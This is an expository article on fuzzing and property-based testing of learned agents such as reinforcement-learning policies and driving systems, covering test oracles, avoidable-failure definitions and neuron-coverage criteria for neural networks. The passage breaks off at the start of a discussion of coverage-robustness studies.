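# Fuzzing learned agents and shrinking their failures to minimal counterexamples

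## How fuzzing and property-based testing apply to a policy

Fuzzing and property-based testing are closely related ways to test software automatically. A testing program generates many inputs, runs the system on each one, and checks whether the run breaks a stated requirement. When a run does, the program usually shrinks the input until it is small enough for a person to read. Engineers built both methods for ordinary code such as parsers, compilers and sorting functions.

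Researchers have since applied fuzzing and property-based testing to learned agents, such as robot controllers and game players trained with reinforcement learning, driving systems, and agents built on large language models (LLMs). *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) collected 18 papers on checking neural networks that make sequences of decisions, more than half of them from 2022 or early 2023. The logic of these systems comes from training rather than from a programmer, so whether the old methods still work depends on what those methods relied on.

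### Property-based testing

Programmers usually test a function by writing down a few inputs and the answers it should give. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) lets Haskell programmers instead write a property, a statement that should hold for every input in some range, and have the computer pick the inputs. For example, joining two lists and reversing the result should give the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. QuickCheck tests this property on randomly generated lists, using 100 cases by default. When Claessen and Hughes deliberately left out the swap in order, QuickCheck reported the lists [2] and [-2, 1] as a counterexample after one test.

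The property also serves as the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a run failed. The generator, the code that produces random inputs, deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, and all 100 tests passed. But random lists are rarely sorted unless they are very short, and they found that only 19 of the 100 cases involved a list with more than one element. In a larger example, an algorithm that matches logical terms against each other, over 95% of the usable cases were trivial. A purpose-built generator reduced that to 20–25%. How much 100 passing random tests reveal therefore depends on the distribution of the inputs, and the same is true when those inputs are traffic scenes.

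Random counterexamples also tend to be big and messy, and the original QuickCheck did not simplify them. A user, Andy Gill, added a function that proposes smaller variants of a failing input, and adapted the tool to look for one that still failed. This step, called shrinking, is now a normal part of property-based testing. It is built into Hypothesis, a Python library that MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds (2019) describe in *Hypothesis*. In an example from the library's documentation, a test draws whole numbers from 0 to 200 and asserts, falsely, that every one is below 50. Any of 151 values would refute the claim, but Hypothesis reports 50, the smallest, which shows exactly where the assertion starts to fail. Hypothesis shrinks an input by simplifying the random choices that produced it and regenerating the input from them. As MacIver and Donaldson (2020) point out in *Test-Case Reduction via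 Test-Case Generation*, every reduced case is therefore one the generator could have produced.

(AI agents can also sit on the other side of the table, as when Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an LLM agent write Hypothesis tests for 100 Python packages, but that is a different use of the same tools, with ordinary code as the thing under test.)

### The coverage-guided fuzzing loop

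QuickCheck learns nothing from a test that passes. Claessen and Hughes considered steering the search by how much of the program each test had exercised and decided against it, partly because measuring this would have meant modifying the compiler. The fuzzer AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) and its successor AFL++ take on that cost. They add small recording instructions to the program under test and use the recordings to decide which inputs are worth building on. Going by AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* and AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the loop runs like this:

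1. **Seed pool.** The user supplies some starting files, which go into a queue.
2. **Selection.** The fuzzer takes the next file and trims it, as far as it can without changing the program's measured behaviour.
3. **Mutation.** It alters the file at random or by simple rules: flipping bits, adding small integers, deleting or duplicating blocks, splicing two files together.
4. **Execution.** It runs the program on the altered file, under a tight time limit.
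5. **Feedback.** The recording instructions note each jump from one block of code to another, and roughly how often it occurred.
6. **Retention.** If the run contained a jump that no earlier run had made, the altered file joins the queue and becomes raw material for later mutations. If not, the fuzzer throws it away. Files that crash or hang the program go into separate folders.

The fuzzer groups jump counts into coarse buckets (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on) so that running a loop 48 times instead of 47 doesn't count as new behavior, but running a block twice instead of once does.

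AFL gets most of its advantage over blind mutation by keeping inputs that reach new code and mutating them further. A file that passes the first of five format checks triggers no bug, but mutating it is far more likely to produce a file that passes the second check than starting again from scratch. In a trial on the Unix program *patch*, starting from a dummy text file, blind mutation exercised 265 distinct jumps, while AFL exercised 2,597 in a comparable number of runs. AFL's own developer ran this trial, which covered only one program and measured code reached rather than bugs found. A companion trial that counted crashes is weak evidence, since AFL found one and blind mutation found none.

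AFL's oracle checks only whether the program crashes or hangs. A property-based tester can check much subtler properties, but it usually searches without feedback from earlier runs. A tester can also use a guided search to look for violations of these subtler properties, and most attempts to fuzz learned agents do some version of this.

### States, actions and policies

Work on learned agents mostly describes their tasks as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process has four parts, ⟨S, A, R, T⟩:

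- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state under T depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action from the current state, and is usually a neural network. Some policies always give the same action in the same state, while others give each action a probability, π(a | s), and draw one. Running a policy from an initial state s₀ produces a trajectory, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, ..., until the task ends or the run reaches the tester's step limit. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward along such trajectories, generally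 with later rewards counting for less. In this literature, "state" often means what the agent observes, which for a car with one camera is much less than the full state of the street.

In a made-up example, a braking policy controls a car, the ego vehicle, as it approaches a stationary truck. Every tenth of a second the policy receives the car's speed, the gap to the truck, and a list of other road users, each with a type, a position and a speed. It outputs a braking force, up to a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. The transition function is the physics of the car together with whatever the other road users do. The reward favours progress and heavily penalises a collision. The tester chooses the initial speed, gap and list of road users, and the property to test is that the car never hits anything.

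One possible test case has a speed of 20 metres per second, a gap of 40 metres, and five other road users: a cyclist in the next lane, an oncoming van, two parked cars and a pedestrian on the pavement. Stopping from speed v at full braking takes v²/(2 × 8) metres, which is 25 metres in this case, so a competent policy can stop with 15 metres to spare. No policy could stop within a gap of 20 metres, so a well-designed generator would leave that case out.

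### The loop with a policy inside it

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) describes a policy test as setting the environment to an initial state, letting the agent interact with it step by step, and passing the result to an oracle. The study re-examines MDPFuzz, a tool from *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) that adapts almost every part of the fuzzing loop to policies.

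| Part of the loop | Ordinary program, AFL | Policy, MDPFuzz | Braking example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test case | An input file | An initial state s₀ | Speed, gap, list of road users |
| Mutation | Flip bits, splice files | Add small random noise to s₀ | Gap 40 m becomes 38.5 m |
| Execution | Run the program once | Run the policy for up to M steps | Simulate the approach to the truck |
| Oracle | Crash or hang | A dangerous state, such as a collision | The car hits something |
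| Feedback | Jumps between code blocks | Total reward and the sequence of states | Penalties, speeds and gaps over time |
| Retention | Keep if a jump or its count is new | Keep if reward fell or the sequence is unusual | Keep if the run went worse, or differently |

MDPFuzz also has a rule for choosing which retained case to mutate next. It changes an initial state by a small random amount ΔS, runs the policy from both versions, and divides the difference in total reward by the size of the change. It picks cases with a higher ratio more often. If narrowing the gap by a metre barely changes the total reward in the braking run, the fuzzer picks that case less often.

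Reward has no real counterpart in AFL's loop. A crash either happens or doesn't, but total reward can fall gradually as runs get worse, so it can guide the search before any collision happens. This helps only if the reward drops near danger. If a braking policy's reward ignores near misses, the fuzzer can't use it to favour a run that stops 10 centimetres from the truck over one that stops 10 metres away.

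Policy tests are also slow. The AFL++ documentation recommends aiming for more than 500 executions per second, or over 21 million in twelve hours. Pang and colleagues describe only thousands of mutations in a twelve-hour campaign, because testing each one requires simulating a whole run. A fuzzer that can rely on volume with a file parser therefore has to select its tests much more carefully with a policy.

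### What changes when the target is a policy

When AFL tests a file parser, the whole input exists before the program starts, whereas a policy tester sets only the starting conditions. Every later observation depends partly on what the policy has already done, so a change at the start affects everything after it. If the cyclist starts half a metre closer, the policy may brake slightly in the first second. The car then reaches every later point a little late and at a lower speed, and by the time it nears the truck, no state matches the original run. Deleting a parked car could have the same effect, even if that car was nowhere near the collision. Shrinking the list of road users can therefore change the whole run as well as shorten the input.

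It also means the tester can't safely edit the middle of a run. Pang and colleagues mutate only the initial state because changing the surroundings partway through would break the run's continuity, and any failure that followed might be impossible on a real road.

However, a changed trajectory does not always change the outcome. Pang and colleagues ran a strong driving policy 1,000 times in the simulator CARLA, in runs of 100 frames, and forced the steering hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames. With one forced frame per run, no run ended in a collision, because the policy steered back. When half the frames were forced, 11.5% of runs ended in a collision. The researchers conclude that testers should look for dangerous states rather than odd individual actions. They tested only one driving policy, with randomly timed errors, and a wrong turn at the worst moment could well do more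 harm.

AFL's feedback signal works poorly on a neural network. A network is mostly a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. The underlying code has branches, but Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which is the same for every input. The braking policy can execute exactly the same lines when it stops safely from 20 metres per second and when it hits the truck from 21. AFL would therefore find nothing new in a near miss from 20.5 and would discard that test case instead of mutating it further. Any new jumps it did record would probably come from the simulator's code and reflect the simulator more than the policy. A fuzzer for policies needs to track activity inside the network (neuron coverage is the best-known version), the states a run passes through, or features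 of the scenario instead.

The last difficulty is randomness. Ordinary programs mostly behave the same way each time they run on the same input. AFL++ measures this with a stability score, which is 100% for most programs. Property-based tools require this consistency. According to Hypothesis' *Flaky failures*, the library raises an error if a failing input passes when replayed, because it can then neither reproduce the failure reliably nor explore the test's behaviour properly. Testing a policy involves randomness by definition, because T is a probability distribution. Some policies also draw their actions at random, and Odena and Goodfellow note that even arithmetic on graphics chips can vary between identical runs.

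Sometimes the tester can remove the problem by fixing the random seed. Mazouni and Gotlieb say this was possible for the walking robot in the original MDPFuzz experiments. They know of no way to do it fully in CARLA, where vehicles entering an intersection choose their next direction at random and the tester can't control the choice. If the cyclist in the braking example wobbles only in some runs, the same test case might end in a collision three times out of ten. If a shrinker then removes the oncoming van, reruns the case once and gets a safe stop, the tester can't tell whether removing the van prevented the collision or the run was one of the seven in ten that would end safely even with the van.

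## What counts as a failure

AFL barely needs a definition of failure, because the operating system reports crashes. When a policy drives a simulated car into a wall, the network and the simulator both keep running normally. The tester therefore has to write an oracle, a check that decides whether a run failed, and both the fuzzer and the shrinker depend on it.

### Judging one run at a time

The simplest oracle is a crash predicate, a yes-or-no condition on the states of a run. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) uses three typical ones. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, a run fails if the car has not passed position 0.5 within 200 steps. In BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot fails if it falls within 300 steps. In CARLA, a car fails if it collides or has not reached its destination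 within 200 steps.

These conditions are exact, but the time limits produce some odd results. A car that waits behind a stalled lorry until step 200 counts as a crash, just like one that drives into the lorry. A walking robot that stands still for 300 steps passes, and so does one that falls at step 301. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) requires the same kind of robot to stay upright and keep crossing the terrain for 2,000 steps, so crash counts from the two studies are not comparable.

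A reward threshold is less work to set up. Kang and colleagues describe a tool, AgentFuzz, that labels a run as failed if its total reward falls below a preset number. But in a total, gains can cancel losses. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) describes the game LunarLander, where each leg that touches the ground adds 100 points and a crash onto the lander's body subtracts 100. By those rules, a lander that sets down both legs and then topples over ends with 100 points. A lander that touches down one leg and hovers until time runs out also ends with 100, so no threshold can separate the two. A threshold also repeats any mistake in the reward function. If the designer forgot to penalise collisions, a policy that collides can pass.

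Requirements that involve time need a richer language. In temporal logic, a tester can write that the gap to the truck always stays above zero, or that whenever a pedestrian is within 10 metres, the car slows to below 5 metres per second within two seconds. Besides a yes or no, such a requirement can produce a robustness score, a number that is positive when the run satisfies the requirement with room to spare and negative when the run violates it. For "the gap always stays above 2 metres", the score is the smallest margin at any time t in the run:

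ρ = minₜ (gap(t) − 2)

An "always" requirement takes its lowest score over time, and an "eventually" requirement takes its highest. Joining two requirements with "and" takes the lower of their scores, and joining them with "or" takes the higher. The score guides the fuzzer towards failures when the reward ignores near misses, because stopping 3 metres from the truck scores lower (1) than stopping 10 metres away (8).

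Robustness scores become unreliable when a requirement mixes units. Suppose the gap must stay above 2 metres and the speed below 30 metres per second. A run with 1 metre to spare on the gap and 0.5 metres per second to spare on speed scores 0.5, the smaller margin, so the fuzzer will push towards speeding, even if the narrow gap is the greater danger. If speed were measured in kilometres per hour, the fuzzer would push towards narrowing the gap instead. Conditional requirements have the same problem as QuickCheck's unsorted lists, because a run in which the car never meets a pedestrian satisfies the pedestrian rule without testing it.

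### Comparing several runs

Sometimes nobody can say what the right behaviour is for a given test case, but it is clear how behaviour on two test cases should relate. *Gimitest* (2026) defines a metamorphic relation for a program P as a rule of this form, for all inputs x and y:

rᵢ(x, y) ⇒ rₒ(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs satisfy the relation rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy the relation rₒ. Mazouni and colleagues give the example of an addition program, which must return the same result for (a, b) as for (b, a), whatever that result is. They also describe a test for driving networks that changes the weather in a camera image and checks that the output stays the same.

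The weather test shows how easily a relation can be wrong. Eniser and colleagues mention another rule in use, that a car should slow by 25% in rain. A policy that sensibly brakes earlier on a wet road obeys this rule but violates the weather test. Even a correct relation is only a necessary condition. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) pairs differently worded instructions to an LLM agent that should lead to the same final state, such as a booked meeting, so an agent that books the wrong day both times still passes.

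Differential comparison means running two systems on the same input and looking for disagreement. If two compilers translate the same program and the compiled versions produce different output, one compiler is usually wrong. But two good drivers may brake at different moments and both stop safely, so policy testers mostly compare outcomes, such as whether one policy hits a truck that the other avoids.

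### Failures that no policy could avoid

Suppose the fuzzer starts the braking policy's car one metre from a wall, at 10 metres per second. The car needs 10²/16 = 6.25 metres to stop, so every possible policy hits the wall. The crash predicate, the robustness score and any sensible reward threshold still classify this as a failure. A fuzzer that searches for low rewards will even favour such cases, because no outcome scores lower than an immediate collision.

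A crash counts as a failure only if some policy could have stopped the car in time. Banning all short gaps would exclude some of these failures. At 3 metres per second the same car needs only 0.56 metres to stop, so a policy that hits the wall from a short gap longer than that has made a mistake.

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, turned this idea into a definition. They write V^π(s) for how well policy π does when it starts in state s, and V*(s) for the best result that any policy could achieve from there. The state s is a bug in π if

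|V^π(s) − V*(s)| > 0

A failure is avoidable if some other policy does better from the same state. To test for collisions, let the score V be 1 if the run avoids one and 0 if it does not. An avoidable failure is then a state where π scores 0 and another policy scores 1. Steinmetz and colleagues note that earlier work on testing such systems had checked only whether π scores 0.

The definition judges whole runs because checking one decision at a time can miss a failure. Suppose two neighbouring rooms each have an exit, and a policy always walks into the other room. If all that matters is getting out, going next door and leaving from there is a good plan, so neither decision is wrong by itself. Yet the policy walks back and forth forever. However, when whole runs are judged, finding a bug doesn't show where the policy made its mistake. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain,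 Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state in that run is also a bug, including the one where the car turned a corner 27 steps before.

Definitions of a bug also differ when outcomes depend on chance. Eniser and colleagues call a state a bug if the policy is more likely to fail from it than the best possible policy. Jain and colleagues call a policy safe from a state only if none of its possible runs from there ends badly, and they count the state as a bug only if the policy under test is unsafe from it and some other policy is safe. Suppose an erratic cyclist makes a 1% risk of collision unavoidable, and the policy under test collides in 60% of runs. This is a bug by the first definition but not by the second, because no policy is completely safe.

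The distinction can greatly change the results. Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies on planning puzzles, using random walks to generate the starting states. In Floortile, a puzzle in which a wrong move can make the goal unreachable, they could check exactly which states were solvable. On average, only 4.6% of the states on which the policy failed had a solution, so counting every failure would have overstated the policy's mistakes more than twentyfold.

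Such exact checks are rarely available. Deciding whether another policy could do better means solving the task, and people usually train a policy because solving the task directly is too slow. Steinmetz and colleagues also proved that optimistic bounds, which planning researchers have many quick methods for calculating, can't confirm a bug. For example, if a bound shows that no solution can take fewer than 20 steps and the policy took 30, 30 may still be the true minimum. The tester needs a better solution, or at least a guarantee that one exists.

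### Failing an easier version of a solved task

Eniser and colleagues found a cheap source of such guarantees in the policy's own successes. If a policy solves a task but fails an easier version of it, the failure must have been avoidable. They call the easier version a relaxation. In the braking example, the argument runs as follows:

1. The policy stops safely in task s, with five other road users.
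2. Task t is the same task with one road user removed, and whatever a policy can achieve in s, some policy can achieve in t.
3. Some policy therefore succeeds in t.
4. The policy under test fails in t.
5. Its failure in t was therefore avoidable.

This is a metamorphic relation between outcomes. The tester only needs to know the task well enough to say which of two versions is easier, and doesn't have to work out the right driving decisions.

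That judgement, step 2, is the weakest part of the argument. Under the strict formal definition, t relaxes s if, for every policy for s, there is a policy for t that succeeds under every random seed for which the first one succeeds. This is plausible in Highway, a simple driving game that Eniser and colleagues built, because the other cars keep a constant speed and never change lanes. With one car fewer, the agent can make the same decisions. In more realistic traffic, the removed car might have been holding up a faster one, which would now reach the junction at the same moment as the agent. For BipedalWalker, Eniser and colleagues treat smoother ground as easier. That is reasonable, but it is far from showing that the relation holds for every policy and every seed.

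Randomness can undermine step 1 as well. Eniser and colleagues offer two versions of the oracle. The first fixes the seed and compares single runs. They acknowledge that a decision that leads to a crash under one seed may still be the best choice across all seeds, so this version can report a bug when the policy was only unlucky. The second estimates the probability of failure from 50 runs per state and reports a bug if any of up to 500 harder states has a lower estimate. This version can also report false bugs, because it compares so many noisy estimates. If a 10% crash risk were unavoidable in the original state and in all 500 harder ones, at least one of the harder states would almost certainly show fewer crashes by luck, and the oracle would report a bug. They considered 50 runs reasonable for their games and left proper confidence bounds to future work.

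The oracle also gives no verdict when the policy fails both versions. A large change makes this more likely, because a policy that fails the easier version will rarely succeed on a much harder one. Eniser and colleagues therefore make one small change at a time, such as adding a single car.

In Highway, where the researchers could compute which failures were avoidable, the fixed-seed version confirmed an average of 71.2 of the 79.8 avoidable failures among the fuzzer's test states. Requiring the policy to choose the same first action in both versions caught only 40.3, which supports comparing outcomes instead of actions. In LunarLander, a separate search showed that at least half of the raw failures were unavoidable.

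Eniser and colleagues designed their relaxations by hand. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, derive them automatically, each with a limit on how much harder one state can be than another. If they establish that t is at most 2 steps harder than s, and the policy needs 10 steps from s but 13 from t, then t is a bug. The method requires a formal description of every action and its effects, which is available for planning puzzles but generally not for driving simulators.

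### Asking a planner whether the task was possible

Mehta and colleagues use differential testing in a tool called AIProbe. It divides the range of each adjustable feature of an environment into 100 equal intervals and samples from all of them, producing 10,000 tasks per random seed. A search planner then tries to solve each task using the same actions as the agent, but without the agent's policy or model of the world. It tries sequences of actions in the simulator, backtracks when one leads to a bad state, and stops after an hour and a half. If the planner succeeds and the agent fails, AIProbe records an agent error. If the planner finds that no solution exists, AIProbe attributes the failure to the environment.

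Mehta and colleagues also built faulty versions of each agent to see whether the method detects real defects. Some lacked important information about their surroundings, some learned or planned with a badly specified reward, and some had both problems. The table gives averages over ten seeds.

| Task | Planner found a solution | Judged impossible | Errors, original agent | Errors, agent missing information |
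|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava (cross a grid without touching lava) | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 2,138 |
| Cooperative navigation (three agents, three landmarks) | 9,939 | 48 | 98 | 4,688 |
| Flappy Bird (fly through gaps between pipes) | 1,375 | 933 | 268 | 833 |
| ACAS Xu (avoid another aircraft) | 9,975 | 25 | 263 | 120 |

Lava is the clearest success. The original agent failed about 6,800 tasks, all of which were impossible. The planner could search these small grids completely, and a plain breadth-first search gave the same results.

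The ACAS Xu results are harder to trust. Mehta and colleagues say the faulty agents made fewer errors than the original because they flew faster and so avoided collisions, but the paper also reports two very different failure totals for the original agent, about 54 and about 483. For BipedalWalker, AIProbe recorded nearly 7,900 failures in 10,000 tasks but could not attribute any of them. Its planner needs a simulator that behaves identically every time, and small rounding errors in the physics engine prevented that.

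The planner also has an unfair advantage, since it can try a plan, see how it ends and start again. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the planner can find a plan that slows the car before the pedestrian is visible. AIProbe would then record an agent error, although the agent had no reason to slow down. Mehta and colleagues deliberately count missing information as a defect in the agent. That makes sense for a designer who could add a sensor, but less so for someone who wants to know whether the policy uses its existing sensors well.

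### When the reference is weak

A failure was avoidable if a reference policy or planner succeeds on the same task, but if the reference also fails, that proves nothing unless its search was complete. In Flappy Bird, AIProbe's planner ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks. In a separate comparison with a half-hour limit, it labelled 817 tasks impossible, while breadth-first search showed this for only 20 and timed out on 8,569. AIProbe's planner may be faster, but it can also miss solutions because it samples action sequences and stops at a maximum depth.

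Steinmetz and colleagues measured how many real failures a tester would discard by relying on a weak oracle. Their oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions from a state, then runs the policy under test. If any of these attempts reaches the goal, the original failure was avoidable, so the oracle confirms it as real. In several puzzles every action can be undone, so every state is solvable, every failure is real, and the oracle should have confirmed them all. It confirmed 97.8% in Transport, but only 65.3% in Blocksworld, 40.7% in Scanalyzer and 19.8% in VisitAll.

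Combining different kinds of reference helps. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) use the intermediate versions that training already produces as alternative policies. They keep 20 of these and run up to five on each test state. The table shows the share of the policy's failures that each method confirmed as avoidable.

| Puzzle | Planning search | Metamorphic relations only | Earlier policies | Combined oracle |
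|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 27.3% | 5.3% | 34.2% | 75.0% |
| Transport | 64.9% | 91.5% | 85.5% | 99.3% |
| Sokoban | 60.1% | 10.5% | 5.1% | 73.2% |
| Floortile | 0.0% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 9.6% |

No single method is best in every domain. The earlier policies did well in Transport but confirmed almost nothing in Sokoban, perhaps because policies from one training run tend to make the same mistakes. The figures for Floortile may be low because the oracles miss real failures, or because most of the failures are unavoidable, as in Steinmetz and colleagues' version of the puzzle.

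A weak reference is also unlikely to discard failures at random. A reference usually fails where the task is difficult, so the confirmed failures will lean towards mistakes on easy tasks. Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a separately trained policy completes the same test case, so their results have the same bias.

A complete search is feasible for some tasks. Jain and colleagues check only whether a policy can stay safe, not whether it reaches the goal efficiently, and their search settled almost all test states in a fraction of a second. They found far fewer bugs when they allowed the alternative policy to depart from the original only once or twice per run. Their tasks had formal models, which a tester working with CARLA lacks. If no reference avoids a crash in CARLA, the tester should list it separately as undecided, because dismissing it as unavoidable may discard a real failure.

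## Coverage measured inside the network

An oracle identifies which runs failed, but a coverage-guided fuzzer also has to choose which passing runs to build on. AFL's record of code jumps reveals little about a neural network, so researchers have tried using the values the network computes on the way to its output instead. They have mostly tested this on image classifiers, but a policy is usually the same kind of network.

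### Counting activated neurons

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, call a neuron activated if its output exceeds a threshold t. If N is the set of neurons and f(n, x) is the output of neuron n on input x, the neuron coverage of a set of tests T is

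NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : f(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tested, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Neuron coverage could therefore still rise after code coverage had reached its limit.

The tool DeepXplore adjusts an input step by step so that it activates new neurons and also makes several similar networks disagree. In one case it darkened a road photograph, and a steering network that had correctly turned left now turned right, into the guardrail. Retraining on such inputs raised accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs (images with tiny changes designed to fool the network). Because DeepXplore searches for both disagreement and coverage, it is unclear how much of the gain came from coverage.

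A policy small enough to check by hand shows how little full coverage can guarantee. It observes one number, x, and outputs the action

a = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The requirement is |a| ≤ 5. At x = 1 the first neuron outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, and at x = −1 the outputs are swapped. With a threshold of 0, these two tests reach 100% neuron coverage, and both actions are safe. But the formula simplifies to a = x, so the policy breaks the requirement whenever x is above 5 or below −5. The same neuron is active at x = 6 as at x = 1, with a larger output, so a fuzzer guided by neuron coverage would get no further feedback after the first two tests.

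Real networks can be almost as easy to cover. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) reached 100% neuron coverage with two inputs on LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They could still find many failing inputs after that.

### Finer criteria

DeepGauge, a set of criteria that Ma and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures how strongly each neuron responds. The tester first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest output.

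- k-multisection coverage divides the range from lowₙ to highₙ into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. If cₙ is that number for neuron n, then KMNC = Σₙ cₙ / (k × |N|).
- Boundary coverage counts outputs outside the range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and L is the set that some test pushes below lowₙ, then NBC = (|U| + |L|) / (2 × |N|). Using the upper side alone gives strong activation coverage, |U| / |N|.
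- Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer on at least one test. If topₖ(x, l) is the set of these neurons in layer l on input x, then TKNC = |⋃ₓ ⋃ₗ topₖ(x, l)| / |N|.

Suppose the training data for the two-neuron policy filled the range from −4 to 4. With k = 4, the inputs ±0.5, ±1.5, ±2.5 and ±3.5 reach every section of both neurons. The inputs ±4.5 push both neurons above their recorded maximum. For all ten inputs, the policy's action stays within the limit of 5. Boundary coverage can't rise above 50%, because a ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero.

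Sun and colleagues (2018) adapted a stricter rule from safety-critical software, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For a program that brakes if the car is "fast and close", MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision by itself. In the network version, neurons in one layer are the conditions and a neuron in the next layer is the decision. Under the sign-sign variant, two inputs cover a pair of neurons (n₁, n₂) in adjacent layers if three things hold:

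1. n₁ has a different sign on the two inputs.
2. n₂ has a different sign on the two inputs.
3. Every other neuron in n₁'s layer keeps its sign.

Coverage is the share of neuron pairs that the tests cover. Other variants replace one or both sign changes with a change in value. For the two-neuron policy, the inputs 1, 0 and −1 reach full sign-sign coverage if zero counts as a separate sign, and again no test fails.

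Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how unusual an input looks to the network. It compares the outputs of many neurons on the new input with their outputs on the training data, using either a distance or an estimated probability. As Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, the tester then divides the range of surprise scores into equal buckets B₁, ..., Bₘ and counts those that contain at least one test:

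SC(T) = |{i : surprise(x) ∈ Bᵢ for some x ∈ T}| / m

TensorFuzz, the tool from Odena and Goodfellow, has no fixed list of items to cover. It stores the activations α(c) of every input c in its pool, often only from the last layer or the one before it. It adds a new input x if

min over c of ‖α(x) − α(c)‖ > L

where ‖·‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance and L is a number the tester sets. In one trial, Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit reader with a deliberately badly written loss function. No image in the dataset caused a numerical error, but TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did.

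Both distance measures can help with the two-neuron policy because its failures lie far from the inputs the policy has already received. With L = 1, TensorFuzz could keep the inputs 1, 2.1, 3.2, 4.3 and then 5.4, which breaks the requirement. Filling a surprise bucket for distances between 1 and 2 from the training data would also require an input beyond 5. If the forbidden actions were instead those between 2.6 and 2.9, neither measure would steer the search towards them.

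Most of these criteria also depend heavily on their settings. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, measured the coverage that standard test sets achieve on LeNet-1 and LeNet-5, which read digits; ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs; and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the runway's centre line.

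| Criterion | LeNet-1 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | 100% | 96.1% | 100% | 67.7% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.5 | 31.0% | 74.0% | 99.2% | 61.8% |
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 23.8% | 67.1% | 14.0% | 52.9% |
| k-multisection, k = 10 | 95.0% | 90.7% | 98.8% | 62.4% |
| k-multisection, k = 1,000 | 60.2% | 59.1% | 71.2% | 43.5% |
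| Boundary coverage | 0.9% | 0.6% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| MC/DC, sign-sign | 5.8% | 10.6% | 24.7% | 27.6% |

For ResNet20, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts coverage from 99% to 14% with the same tests. A tester aiming for 90% coverage would stop at a threshold of 0.5 but be far short of the target at 0.75.

### Why the argument from program coverage fails

The case for measuring coverage in ordinary programs is short:

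1. A bug sits in some piece of code.
2. A test that never executes that piece can't reveal the bug.
3. So if the tests leave code unexecuted, they can't reveal any bugs it contains.

Full coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests find every bug. A line that divides by a variable fails only when the variable is zero, and a test can execute it many times without that happening. But tests can't find a bug in a line they never execute, so gaps in coverage show the programmer where the tests would miss any bug.

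Step 2 fails for a network because the computer calculates every neuron on every input, and an "inactive" neuron still passes a number to the next layer. Pei and colleagues argue that a neuron with an output of zero has no influence on the neurons after it, so it resembles a skipped statement. But that lack of influence may be what goes wrong. Suppose one neuron in a driving network responds to pedestrians but stays at zero when a pedestrian wears a dark coat. A test with such a pedestrian reveals the defect without activating the neuron, because the car doesn't brake.

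Step 1 is doubtful too, since a network's mistake usually depends on many weights at once. In Pei and colleagues' own hypothetical example, a network with a "nose" neuron and a "red" neuron mistakes a clown's face for a car because it was never trained on a face with a red nose. An ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car activates the second, so two routine photographs cover both neurons without testing the clown. Criteria that count combinations of neurons address this more directly, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Even covering every combination wouldn't help with the two-neuron policy, where the same combination of active neurons is safe at x = 1 and unsafe at x = 6.

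Coverage could still be useful without this argument if activating new neurons tends to correlate with finding failures. Experiments can test whether it does.

### What the critical studies found

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained 25 image classifiers, attacked each with three methods for making adversarial images, and retrained it separately on the images from each method, which gave them 100 networks. They then compared eight coverage measures with estimates of robustness, meaning how much an image can be altered before the network's answer changes. The experiment took over 6,100 GPU hours.

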